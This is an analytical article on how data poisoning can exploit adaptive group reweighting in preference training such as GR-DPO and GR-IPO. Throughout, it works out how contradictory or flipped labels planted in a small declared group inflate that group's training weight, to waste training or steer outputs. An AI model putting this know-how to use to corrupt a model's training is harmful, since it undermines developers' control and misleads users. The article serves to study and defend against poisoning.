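# Data poisoning attacks that exploit adaptive group reweighting in preference training

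## Preference training with declared groups and what an attacker can change

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. People compare two answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce the kind of answer they preferred. Most methods treat all the comparisons as one pool and minimize the average error. Some newer methods first sort the comparisons by group, for instance by the country of the people who made them, and during training give more weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst. This is meant to keep a large group's preferences from overriding a small group's.

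That weighting rule may make training vulnerable to data poisoning, the corruption of a model by tampering with its training data. If groups with high error get more weight, someone who keeps a small group's error high, say by adding contradictory labels, might gain influence far beyond the group's share of the data. The evidence for this attack is indirect, and no published experiment seems to have run it from start to finish on a language model. Researchers have measured some of the steps in other settings and proved others for simplified models, and the rest are derived from the training formulas. Jian and Yang (2026) came close in *TPO*. Their method includes group reweighting, and they trained it on data with flipped labels, but they switched the group reweighting off for that test.

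### From a comparison to a loss

The unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response a person preferred. To learn from such pairs a trainer needs some assumption about where preferences come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and assumes that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

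exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance; a lead of 2 means about 88%.

Older pipelines train a separate reward model to estimate the scores and then train the language model to earn high ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model. As Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, set out, one can write the score in terms of the language model itself, by asking how much likelier the model makes a response than a frozen reference copy does. The difference between the two scores is the margin:

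margin = β · [ log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the same for the reference copy, and β is a scaling constant (Jian and Yang use 0.1). Relative to the reference copy, a positive margin means that the model favors the first response, a negative margin means that it favors the second, and zero means that it is indifferent. A model with a zero margin may still give one response a much higher probability than the other, if the reference copy does so by the same ratio.

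If the label favors the first response, the DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(margin). If the label favors the second, the sign of the margin flips. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cover both cases by storing the label as +1 or −1 and multiplying the margin by it. An attacker who flips a label therefore only has to change its sign.

Training normally begins with the model as an exact copy of the reference. Jian and Yang, for example, use one fine-tuned model in both roles. Every ratio in the margin is then 1, every logarithm is 0, and the loss on every pair is −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693. Honest and poisoned pairs have the same loss at the first step, so it can't be used to tell which group holds bad labels. Later the losses spread out. A pair with a margin of 2 in the direction of its label has a loss of 0.127, while a pair with a margin of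 2 in the wrong direction has a loss of 2.127.

### Why averages neglect minorities, and what a declared group is

Suppose a dataset holds 100 labels on the same prompt and the same two responses. Ninety come from a majority that prefers response A and ten from a minority that prefers B. If nothing in the prompt identifies who is asking, the model must use the same margin for all 100 labels. The average loss is lowest where σ(margin) = 0.9, a margin of about 2.2 in favor of A. The majority's loss then falls to 0.105, while the minority's rises to 2.303, more than three times its value before training. The overall average still falls to 0.325, so training looks successful if judged by the average alone.

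An and Du (2026) argue in a review of the field, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that average training is in effect a vote. They report a proof that, when the model has no information about how people differ, the standard Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank. They expect "minority erasure" to be one of the resulting failures.

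Ramesh and colleagues attach the group's name or description to the prompt, which lets the model answer each group differently. This removes only part of the problem. A small group may still lose out because it supplies few training steps, and some groups are harder to fit even with equal amounts of data. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used DPO to fit separate copies of four language models to each of 13 US demographic groups. Men and women each got 13,500 pairs on the same questions, but the share of unseen questions on which the model chose the group's most common answer rose about three times as much for women as for men. Because each group was trained separately, the experiment doesn't measure competition between groups, but the result explains why a trainer might set weights by loss as well as by headcount.

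To do so, the trainer needs to know which pairs belong together. A declared group is a set of preference pairs that carry the same tag, which the trainer takes as given. Ramesh and colleagues consider demographic groups, teams within a company, and subjects such as math or chemistry. Their main example uses a survey of global opinion and a small open model, Gemma-2B. The groups are five countries: Japan with 712 data points, Nigeria with 572, Egypt with 570, India with 376, and China with 309, or 12% of the data. For each question, the answer that most people in the country chose becomes the preferred response, and a randomly drawn alternative becomes the rejected one.

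GR-DPO, a group-robust form of DPO, raises the weight of groups with high accumulated loss. It also scales each group's updates by the group's size. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a paper on answering questions about EU financial regulation, says this keeps small groups from being at a disadvantage. *STaR-DRO* (2026) proposes extending a related form of reweighting to preference training, to help groups that are "harder, noisier, rarer" than the rest. Rarity and difficulty are good reasons to give a group more weight, but noise is a more problematic reason because an attacker can create it.

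The attack applies to methods that exist in papers and code, but whether any deployed product uses them is unknown. No developer appears to have disclosed group-adaptive weighting of preference data in a deployed model, though this is weak evidence because a company could use such weights without publishing the fact. The two nearest cases weight something other than groups of preference data. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes researchers at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning method, and adapts weights toward the worst-performing task. It does so on research models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, with automatically checked rewards instead of preference pairs. The other case is Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a released model that *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) takes as a starting point. The model's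 training framework adjusts the weights of text domains during pretraining, before any preference data is used.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways to poison a fixed preference dataset. In label flipping, the attacker reverses the labels on some existing pairs, so the dataset stays the same size. In data injection, the attacker appends new pairs. Each flip replaces an honest label with a false one, and a small declared group has few pairs to flip. In the country example, an attacker on the Chinese data can flip at most 309. Injection has no such limit and lets the attacker choose the prompts, but it makes the group larger, which affects any method that scales by group size.

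The attacker considered here can do either, within one small group. The attacker could be an annotator, a contractor who collects a particular country's labels, a contributor to a public dataset, or even an ordinary user. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examines attacks through public datasets because developers commonly train on public preference data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who controls only the prompts and the votes, while the model writes every response. This user gets around the limit by asking the model to flip a coin and give one of two answers accordingly, then voting for the false one. An attacker who only wants to create disagreement doesn't need a false answer, because two opposite votes on the same two answers conflict whatever the answers say.

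The attacker cannot edit the training code, change how the trainer computes the loss, set the group weights directly, or alter pairs in other groups. The only weakness on the trainer's side is the tag that declares a pair's group. If the trainer trusts a tag naming a country or team, the attacker can join that group just by choosing its tag. Some trainers form groups without such tags. In one experiment, Jian and Yang cluster the text of prompts and responses into six groups, the smallest of which holds 3% of the training data. An attacker would then have to write text that falls in the right cluster, which is probably harder than picking a tag, though nobody seems to have tested this.

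The attacker may or may not know the weighting rule. An and Du point out that people who understand how a system aggregates preferences have a reason to misreport their own. The same is true of an annotator who knows that high loss brings high weight, and who can then pick the group where each false label has the most effect. An attacker who doesn't know the rule raises a group's loss just as much by adding the same conflicting labels, but can't be sure that the higher loss will bring more influence, because under plain average training it would not.

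### What the attacker might want

An attacker may aim to waste training weight by pulling it toward pairs from which the model can learn nothing, which leaves less for every other group. This sabotages training without teaching the model any particular behavior, and it requires only conflicting labels.

An attacker may instead want to harm the group itself by making the model serve its real members badly. Extra weight might work against this attacker, because the group's honest pairs gain weight along with the poisoned ones. The outcome should depend on the mix of honest and false labels inside the group, and on whether the false labels concern the same questions as the honest ones.

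An attacker's most ambitious aim is to steer the answers that everyone gets, for example toward a product or a false claim. This requires directional pairs, which are poisoned pairs that all push the model toward the same answer. The effect must also spread beyond the group, which is far from guaranteed. Where the group's name is part of the prompt, as in GR-DPO, the model could learn the attacker's answer for that group alone. Defenders also have less research to draw on for this kind of attack. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that work on fixed preference datasets has mostly dealt with random noise and distribution shift, and finds a gap in work on attacks designed to produce a chosen behavior.

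These aims call for different labels, so this section uses "contradictory" only for pairs that conflict within a group, where one pair prefers A to B and another prefers B to A on the same prompt. No model can fit both, even if it sees the group's name, because both pairs carry the same name. A group can also be consistent but disagree with everyone else, like the minority in the example of 100 labels. A model can fit both that group and the majority if it sees the group's name. Without the name it cannot fit both, and the minority's loss stays high even though its labels are honest.

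GR-DPO was designed to handle disagreement between groups. Ramesh and colleagues say that different groups may see the same prompt and favor different responses, so a trainer who treated this as a sign of poisoning would throw out data from the minorities the method is meant to protect. Conflict inside a group looks more suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how the trainer built the data. In the country example, each question enters with the most popular answer as the winner, so a nation split 55 to 45 looks unanimous, and contradictory pairs would stand out. In a dataset of raw individual votes, honest people often contradict each other, so an attacker's conflicting labels would be hard to spot.

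An attacker who wants to steer the model would need conflicting labels to raise the group's weight and directional labels to make use of that weight. Both kinds have to share the same small group. Each directional pair that the model learns to fit lowers the group's loss, which reduces the extra weight the group receives.

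## How a group's loss becomes training weight

How much an attacker gains by keeping a small group's loss high depends on the rule that turns loss into weight. Ramesh and colleagues publish the full rule for GR-DPO, so anyone can calculate its effect on a single preference pair.

### The GR-DPO objective and algorithm

Plain DPO minimizes the average loss over all pairs. GR-DPO minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest one. If L_g(π) is the average DPO loss of model π on group g, the objective is

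min_π max_α Σ_g α_g · L_g(π), where every α_g ≥ 0 and Σ_g α_g = 1

Here α_g is the group weight, which is group g's current share of the training objective. If the model were fixed, the weighted loss would be highest with all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Ramesh and colleagues treat training as a zero-sum game in which one player changes the model to lower the weighted loss and the other changes the weights to raise it.

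Their algorithm lets each player move a little at a time. N is the number of pairs in the dataset, N_g is the number in group g, and η is a step size that the trainer chooses. Every training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a group at random, with probability N_g/N, and then draw one pair from it. This is the same as drawing a pair at random from the whole dataset.
2. Compute the loss on that pair and multiply the group's weight by exp(η · N · loss / N_g).
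3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. The groups that were not drawn lose a little weight here.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the pair, multiplied by N · α_g / N_g, where α_g is the new weight.

The paper prints the loss in this algorithm as log σ(margin), which is negative. Used as written, this loss would shrink the weight of badly fitted groups and train the model toward the rejected responses. The missing minus sign is a typo, since the objective and the appendix both have −log σ(margin).

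The factor N/N_g in steps 2 and 4 compensates for small groups being drawn less often. A group with 2% of the pairs supplies about 2% of the draws, but the contribution of each draw is multiplied by 50. These effects cancel on average, so the logarithm of a group's weight grows by η · L_g per step before renormalization, regardless of the group's size.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that averaging the models from all T training steps gives a model whose worst-group loss approaches the best achievable, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T. The proof needs a convex loss, which holds if training changes only the last layer of the network, but not if it changes all of them. The guarantee is also weaker when one group is very small. With five groups, shrinking the smallest from 20% of the data to 2% makes the main factor in the error bound about three times as large.

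### Why a lasting gap compounds

The algorithm never resets the weights. Each one is a running product of all the multiplications since training began, so it reflects a group's accumulated loss, not just its latest. If two groups start with equal weights, then after T steps the ratio between them is roughly

α_a / α_b ≈ exp( η · Σ_t [ L_a(t) − L_b(t) ] )

If the gap in loss between two groups stays the same, the sum inside the exponential grows by the same amount every step, so the ratio of their weights grows exponentially. A small gap that lasts can therefore change the ratio more than a large one that training soon closes.

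When a group's loss comes down to the level of the others, the group therefore keeps the weight it has gained. Its weight starts to fall only when its loss drops below theirs. At the start of training, when every pair still has the same loss, the average weights don't change.

### Leverage

The multiplier in step 4 also shows how much influence one pair has. Under plain average training, the trainer draws each pair with probability 1/N and applies its gradient once. GR-DPO draws each pair with the same probability but multiplies its gradient, so one pair pulls on the model harder by a factor of

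leverage = α_g · N / N_g

A leverage of 1 means that the pair counts as much as it would in plain training. Leverage always averages 1 over the whole dataset, so if it rises for one group, it must fall elsewhere. A group's leverage peaks at N/N_g, when the group holds all the weight.

Leverage multiplies the pull a pair already has under DPO, which is stronger when the model fits the pair poorly. The pull factor is 0.12 for a pair with a margin of 2 in the direction of its label and 0.88 for a pair with the same margin in the wrong direction.

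For example, a dataset of 10,000 pairs might have one group of 200 pairs and four of 2,450 each. All five groups start with a weight of 0.20, η is 0.01, and the small group's loss stays 0.4 above that of the others for 1,000 steps. The gap adds 0.004 to the exponent at each step, or 4 in total, so the small group's weight becomes e⁴, or about 55, times that of each other group. Its share of the total weight is then 55/(55 + 4), or about 0.93.

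| Training steps | Small group's weight | Leverage of a pair in the small group | Leverage of a pair in any other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 250 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.65 | 32 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 47 | 0.07 |

These figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in a training run. The small group's influence has two separate sources. It starts with the same weight as groups twelve times its size, which gives it a leverage of 10 before any loss has accumulated. The loss gap then multiplies that leverage by almost five.

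The assumption of a constant gap would probably fail with unpoisoned data. As the small group gains weight, the model trains harder on it, so its loss should fall. The other groups get less training, so their losses may rise. Both changes narrow the gap, and in theory the game settles where every group that still has weight has the same loss. The small group's weight grows unchecked only if something stops its loss from falling.

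Even when the gap in loss is constant, the small group's final weight depends a good deal on chance, because the trainer draws from that group only about 20 times in 1,000 steps. If the small group's loss is 0.693 and the other groups' loss is 0.293, each draw from the small group multiplies its weight by about 1.41, while each draw from a large group multiplies that group's weight by 1.01. The small group would end with a weight of about 0.77 if it were drawn 16 times and about 0.98 if it were drawn 24 times.

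The step size, η, matters more. In their synthetic tests of GR-DPO, Ramesh and colleagues set η to 0.5, 50 times the value in the example. On this dataset, that setting would multiply the small group's weight by about 34 million the first time one of its pairs came up. Someone training on such uneven groups would have to choose a far smaller η, and that choice determines whether a lasting gap in loss dominates training within a few hundred steps or hardly matters by the end.

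Adding pairs to the group lowers each pair's leverage, because N_g grows, but it doesn't lower the attacker's total influence. Suppose an attacker adds 200 pairs to the group's 200 honest ones. Under plain training, the new pairs would make up about 2% of the objective. Under GR-DPO, they get half of the group's weight, which is 10% of the objective at the start and about 47% if the group's weight reaches 0.93.

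How the trainer samples pairs doesn't change their relative influence. In an appendix, Ramesh and colleagues analyze a version that picks every group equally often and drops the factor N/N_g from both updates. A pair in a small group is then drawn more often but counts for less each time, and the two effects cancel. They prefer the version that keeps the factor because it was numerically more stable.

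### What the weights did in experiments

The synthetic tests used 300 preference pairs from two artificial groups and a simple linear model in place of a language model. When the groups differed both in size (20% and 80% of the data) and in how hard they were to fit, GR-DPO gave a clearly lower worst-group loss than plain DPO and also beat a version with fixed weights that correct only for group size. When the groups differed only in size, its advantage over the fixed weights was small. Most of the benefit of adaptive weights therefore comes from differences in difficulty, which the rule measures only by loss.

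For their test on a real language model, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on the five-country survey data, GlobalOpinionQA, using GR-IPO rather than GR-DPO. GR-IPO has the same kind of group weights but replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. The squared loss is smallest when the model favors the preferred response by a fixed amount, so it doesn't reward ever larger margins. They first fine-tuned the model on each country's most popular answers, then compared GR-IPO with the unweighted method over five random seeds. GR-IPO lowered the loss of the worst-fitted country, raised the lowest accuracy of any country, and narrowed the spread between countries.

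The weight curves are the most direct evidence on the first step of the attack. Weight rose for the second and fifth groups and fell for the other three. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, those two are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data, while China, which has the least, is among the groups whose weight fell. The model classified the two groups that gained weight worst before this stage of training, which the researchers attribute to the base model. The weights therefore followed poor fit rather than small group size, as the formulas predict.

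No country came close to dominating the training. The published plot's scale is marked from 0.1 to 0.4, and at a weight of 0.4 an Egyptian pair would have a leverage of only about 1.8. Even if China had all the weight, a Chinese pair's leverage could not exceed 8.2, because the groups are much closer in size than those in the worked example. The speeds are hard to compare. Under the settings used, the squared loss starts at 2,500 on every pair, which probably explains why the step size for the weights was just 5 × 10⁻⁷. The researchers also halved that step whenever they cut the learning rate. The experiment shows that a group's weight rises when its genuine preferences are hard to fit, but it did not include a poisoned group.

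### The size adjustment in group DRO

GR-DPO adapts group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), an older method that minimizes the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced the version with gradual, exponential weight updates in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings.

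Their experiments also show when such weights have no effect. A large network can often fit its training data perfectly, which leaves every group's training loss close to zero and no gap for the weights to act on. On a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognize hair color, plain training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With much stronger regularization, which stops a network from fitting every example, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% with plain training and 86.7% with group DRO. Group weights have a strong effect only where some loss remains, and bad labels are one cause of remaining loss.

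Small groups had a further problem, which was that models did much worse on new examples from them than on the training examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a bonus to each group's loss before comparing the groups:

adjusted loss = L_g + C / √N_g

The trainer tunes the constant C. On a set of bird photographs whose smallest group had 56 of the 4,795 training images, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On the celebrity photographs, the gain was about one point. The best value of C for the birds was 2. At 4, the adjustment was too strong, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

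GR-DPO doesn't include this bonus, but a trainer could easily add it. In the worked example, C = 2 would add 0.14 to the loss of the 200-pair group and 0.04 to that of the others. This 0.10 difference remains however well the model fits the small group. After 1,000 steps, it would raise the small group's weight from 0.20 to 0.41 if the groups' real losses were equal, and from 0.93 to 0.97 if the small group's real loss were 0.4 higher. The right C for preference data could well differ from the one for bird photographs, so these numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect.

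Choosing C and η well is hardest when a group is tiny. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, retested group DRO and other methods on images with scarce data. They found that tuning was unreliable when the validation set, the held-out data for choosing settings, had too few minority examples. The survey experiment had the same problem, since a tenth of the data went to validation and China's share was about 31 items. An accuracy of 70% on 31 items has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a trainer could easily pick a step size that gives a small group too much weight without noticing.

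### Methods that weight by reward

A low reward score, like a high label loss, can also be a sign that a model serves a group badly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate reward model for each group to score responses as that group would. The groups don't have to be declared, because the procedure assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains that person's choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned annotators, and repeats until the assignments settle. The language model then writes responses, and at each round the trainer finds the group whose reward model scores them lowest and updates the language model using only that group's reward model.

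This removes GR-DPO's running product. The choice of group depends on the current scores, so doing badly for 1,000 rounds doesn't give a group more weight in the next one. However, the group that is currently worst off receives the whole update. The group is also chosen by its reward scores rather than its loss. Contradictory labels make a reward model hard to fit but don't necessarily lower its scores, so an attacker would have to manipulate the scores themselves.

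Chakraborty and colleagues showed that a single reward model can fail a smaller group. Its accuracy on one of two simulated groups was 70.4% when the groups were equal in size, but fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times larger. With a reward model per group, a 7-billion-parameter language model performed well for both groups. However, the annotators in that test were evenly split between the groups, so it provides little evidence about very small groups. *MPO* (2025), a later paper on combining preferences, describes the approach as resource-intensive because it needs several reward models plus reinforcement learning, and says that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

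*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated an experiment from the original paper, in which a majority prefers positive film reviews and a minority prefers short ones, and varied the minority's share of the data. The minority needed a share of about 20% before it came near parity. Below that, the method still optimized for the group with the lowest reward, but it used a poor estimate of what that group wanted. The known error bound for a group's reward model depends on the number of pairs from that group alone, and it shrinks only with the inverse square root of that number.

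They propose training one layer of features on all groups' data and using each group's own data only to learn how to combine those features. A small group then needs far fewer pairs, provided its preferences have something in common with those of other groups. They report win rates up to 20% higher than with separate reward models. Their criticism doesn't apply directly to GR-DPO, which trains one model on all the pairs, but both methods can give a group that supplies little data a large influence.

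### Limiting how far the weights can move

In GR-DPO, a group's weight can rise to 1 unless the trainer uses an optional parameter that mixes in fixed weights. Jian and Yang's TPO keeps the group weights within a set distance of the groups' shares of the training data. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so a limit of 0.1 lets one group gain at most 0.1 above its share. In the worked example, the small group's weight could then rise from 0.02 to at most 0.12, which caps its leverage at 6. TPO reduces to GR-DPO when the limit is wide enough to allow any weights and TPO's other protections are switched off.

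Those other protections work inside each group. One slightly shifts the model's internal representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss most, then trains on the shifted version. The other adds a penalty on large positive margins to allow for some wrong labels. In plain DPO, a larger margin always lowers a pair's loss, but if the trainer allows for 5% wrong labels, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.94 and rises beyond it.

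TPO computes the group weights from the loss after both adjustments, so a group can gain weight if its loss is very sensitive to small changes in its prompts, even if its ordinary loss is unremarkable. The trainer also takes a small batch from every group at each step, which should make the weights more stable than in GR-DPO, where one draw from a small group can change them sharply.

Adaptive group weights can make very little difference when labels are clean. Jian and Yang tested the group weights separately from the rest of the method, on two small language models and with group proportions that changed between training and testing. Compared with plain DPO, group weighting alone raised worst-group accuracy from 76.15% to 76.76% on one model and lowered it from 83.44% to 83.39% on the other. The full method reached 81.65% on the first model, so most of its gain over plain DPO came from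 the other two components or from the combination.

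## How contradictory labels keep a group's loss high

Contradictory labels can keep a group's loss from falling no matter how much the model trains on that group. The lowest loss a model can reach on such labels can be derived from the loss formulas. Whether a real training run stays above that minimum depends on the model and on how the attacker words the pairs. The relevant experiments used ordinary classification tasks instead of preference data.

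### The loss floor

Suppose a group holds many labels on one prompt and the same two responses, and a share p of them favors response A. The model has a single margin m for this comparison, so its average loss is

L(m) = −p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − p. The loss falls as the margin rises until σ(m) = p, and then it climbs again. At the lowest point the model's preference matches the split in the labels, and the loss is

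loss floor = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

The floor on the loss is the entropy of the labels, a standard measure of how unpredictable they are. It is 0.325 if 90% of the labels agree, 0.562 if 75% agree, and 0.693 if they split evenly.

The last figure is log 2, which is also the loss on every pair before training. A group with evenly split labels therefore starts at its lowest possible loss, while the other groups' losses fall. The worked example assumed a constant gap of 0.4. An evenly split group would produce that gap once the other groups' losses had fallen to 0.293, which takes a margin of only about 1.08 in the direction of their labels.

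Such a group also makes the untrained model an optimal solution to GR-DPO's objective. No model can bring the highest group loss below 0.693, and the untrained model already has that loss on every group. The convergence proof by Ramesh and colleagues still holds, but it no longer guarantees any improvement over the starting point. A real run would still learn something from the other groups, because the group weights take time to shift.

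Most groups under attack would also contain honest pairs, which dilute the effect. If an attacker adds 200 contradictory pairs on new prompts to the small group's 200 honest ones, and the model fits honest pairs equally well in every group, the loss gap is 0.2 instead of 0.4. After 1,000 steps, the group's weight would be about 0.65 instead of 0.93. The attacker could restore the full gap with the same number of pairs by copying each honest pair and reversing its label, so that every comparison in the group is evenly split. This requires access to the honest pairs and also cancels out the real members' preferences.

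Flipping existing labels is a less reliable way to keep a group's loss high. If each comparison appears only once, no other label contradicts the flipped one, so the lowest achievable loss stays at zero. Flips raise that minimum only where the dataset has several labels for the same comparison.

### Losses add up while gradients cancel

A label for A pulls the margin up with strength 1 − σ(m), and a label for B pulls it down with strength σ(m). In the gradient that Ramesh and colleagues derive, this strength multiplies a direction that makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and reversing the label reverses that direction. At a margin of zero, the two labels pull in opposite directions with equal strength, 0.5, so together they don't move the model.

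The weight update uses the loss, which is never negative, so the two labels' losses can't cancel. Each label adds 0.693 to the group's accumulated loss. The pair therefore draws weight to the group without pushing the model toward either answer, which suits an attacker who only wants to waste training weight.

The gradients from two contradictory labels cancel exactly only when the model is indifferent between the responses. Training on similar prompts from other groups may move the model's margin on the contested comparison to 2, for example. The average loss on the two labels then rises to 1.127, well above its minimum, and the group gains weight faster. The label that the model now fits badly also produces a gradient about seven times as large as the other's. Contradictory labels therefore push the model back toward indifference when it learns a preference from other groups, and this push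 grows with the group's weight.

The labels also cancel only on average, because GR-DPO draws one pair at a time. At a leverage of 47, several draws in a row for the same answer would noticeably shift the model toward that answer before later draws shifted it back. The model would not move if the trainer put both labels in the same batch.

### The squared loss has a higher floor

GR-IPO, the version that Ramesh and colleagues ran on a language model, uses the loss (h − 1/(2β))² on each pair, where h is the margin in the direction of the label, before multiplication by β. If a share p of the labels favor response A, the average loss is lowest when the margin toward A is (2p − 1)/(2β), where it equals p(1 − p)/β². For evenly split labels, this minimum is 1/(4β²), or 25 at β = 0.1, the same as the loss before training.

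| Labels favoring A | DPO floor | Share of starting loss | IPO floor (β = 0.1) | Share of starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 100% | 25 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.562 | 81% | 18.75 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.325 | 47% | 9 | 36% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

A perfectly fitted group has zero loss under either method, so the floor can create a gap of at most 0.693 with DPO and 25 with IPO. At the same step size, the IPO gap adds 36 times as much to the exponent that determines the weights. With η = 0.01, an evenly split group would on average have 55 times the weight of a perfectly fitted one after about 580 steps of DPO or 16 steps of IPO.

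The gap in loss between contradictory and consistent groups also opens earlier in training under IPO than under DPO. IPO loss reaches zero at a margin of 0.5 for any β, while DPO loss at that margin is still 0.474. When consistent groups reach that margin, the gap is at its maximum under IPO but at less than a third of its maximum under DPO.

A trainer who switches to the squared loss has to shrink the step size, as Ramesh and colleagues did. In their synthetic tests, the step size η was 0.5 for GR-DPO and 0.01 for GR-IPO with β = 0.1. Multiplying each by the largest possible gap gives 0.35 and 0.25 per step, so the two methods would react to a contradictory group at similar speeds. The higher floor is mainly a danger to someone who changes the loss but keeps the old step size.

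On Gemma-2B, evenly split labels would hold a group's loss at its starting value of 2,500, but with the small step size, this would add only 0.00125 per step to the exponent in the group's weight. The researchers reduced the step size only after 4,000 iterations without improvement on validation data. Over 4,000 steps, the exponent could reach 5, enough to make a contradictory group about 150 times as heavy as a perfectly fitted one. The actual ratio would be lower because the other groups need time to fit.

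That learning-rate schedule may give an attacker a second way to do damage because it depends on the worst group's validation loss. A random split would probably put some of the contradictory pairs in the validation data, so the worst group's loss would hardly improve. After 4,000 iterations, the schedule would then cut the learning rate tenfold even if every other group were still learning.

### Memorization and early stopping

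The loss floor exists only where the model has to use the same margin for conflicting labels. If an attacker submits "Which phone should I buy?" with A labeled as preferred and "What phone should I get?" with B labeled as preferred, a large model can learn to answer the two prompts differently. Each comparison then has a single label, and as Ramesh and colleagues explain in an appendix, DPO treats a single label as if everyone agreed with it. The loss on each pair can therefore fall to zero, and the contradiction no longer raises the group's average loss.

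Zhai (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Contextures*, proves that group weights matter little once a model can fit every training example. The theorem covers linear models trained with squared loss that have more parameters than training examples. If the inputs are linearly independent and every example's weight settles at some positive value, any weighting scheme leads to exactly the same model as plain training. For very wide neural networks, the resulting models are almost the same. Zhai illustrates the result with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Plain training, fixed weights and group DRO all produced the same model unless regularization was strong enough to keep the training loss above zero.

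This theorem doesn't cover contradictory labels on identical text, because two copies of the same comparison are not linearly independent and no model can fit both labels. The theorem's other condition may fail too, because group DRO can push the weights of the remaining groups toward zero. An attacker therefore does best by repeating the exact wording, although exact repeats are also the easiest for a trainer to find. Paraphrases are harder to find, but a model can memorize their labels more easily.

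Even with paraphrases, memorization takes time. If the model in the worked example needed 500 steps to memorize the conflicting pairs, the group's weight would already have reached 0.65, and GR-DPO doesn't reset it. A trainer who stops early, one of Zhai's remedies for making weights effective, may stop before the weight falls again. But a leverage of 32 at that point makes updates on the conflicting pairs much larger, which should speed up memorization. No published experiment seems to have measured which effect is larger in preference training.

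### Honest disagreement looks the same

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes noise in preference labels to subjectivity, inconsistent behavior and changes of mind, and argues that collecting more data is unlikely to remove it. Any dataset that keeps individual votes will therefore have groups whose minimum loss is above zero before any attack.

These floors can differ substantially between honest groups. If people in one country agree 90% of the time and people in another agree 75% of the time, their losses will differ by 0.24 even when the model fits both as well as possible. With η = 0.01, that gap would give the more divided country about 11 times the other's weight after 1,000 steps, although its loss cannot be reduced any further. The weighting rule has this flaw even without an attack, which is why some proposals subtract each group's lowest achievable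 loss, an approach known as minimax regret. Because honest disagreement can also keep a group's loss high, a persistently high loss is weak evidence of poisoning.

### What experiments with wrong labels found

*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) contains the most direct test with declared groups. Its training data had two groups of 450 examples and one of 100. The experimenters flipped a random 20% of the labels in one of the large groups and used a model too simple to memorize them. That group's loss stayed above the others', and group DRO ended up training on it alone, giving no weight to the small clean group, the kind it is meant to protect. If the loss was logistic, the formula above gives the noisy group a minimum loss of 0.50.

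The learned parameters also varied more, with a variance of 1.88 across six runs, compared with 0.32 for an alternative that accounts for how groups affect one another. The alternative also did better in a second test, which used handwritten digits and ResNet-18, a much larger network. According to *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023), a thesis that reports the same work, that test randomized all the labels in the first group.

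This is good evidence that bad labels in one group can pull the weights toward that group, at least when the model can't memorize the labels. However, the noise was random, and the noisy group held 45% of the data. The formulas suggest that a small group would behave the same way, since the weights depend on average loss and not on group size, but the experiment didn't include one.

The other well-known experiment uses methods that weight individual examples. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) compares plain training with two robust methods on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. CVaR trains only on the fraction of examples with the highest loss, while χ²-DRO gives examples above a loss threshold more weight the higher their loss is. Neither method uses group tags in training, but the paper reports accuracy separately by race and sex.

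On the original 5,049 training examples, both robust methods were less accurate than plain training, and their accuracy fluctuated from one pass to the next. Their training losses fell smoothly, so the researchers ruled out a failure of the optimizer. They then ran five rounds of training a plain model and deleting the 200 examples with the highest loss. On the remaining 4,049 examples, the robust methods became stable and accurate. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned dataset, plain training performed only slightly worse, while both robust methods performed much worse and became unstable again.

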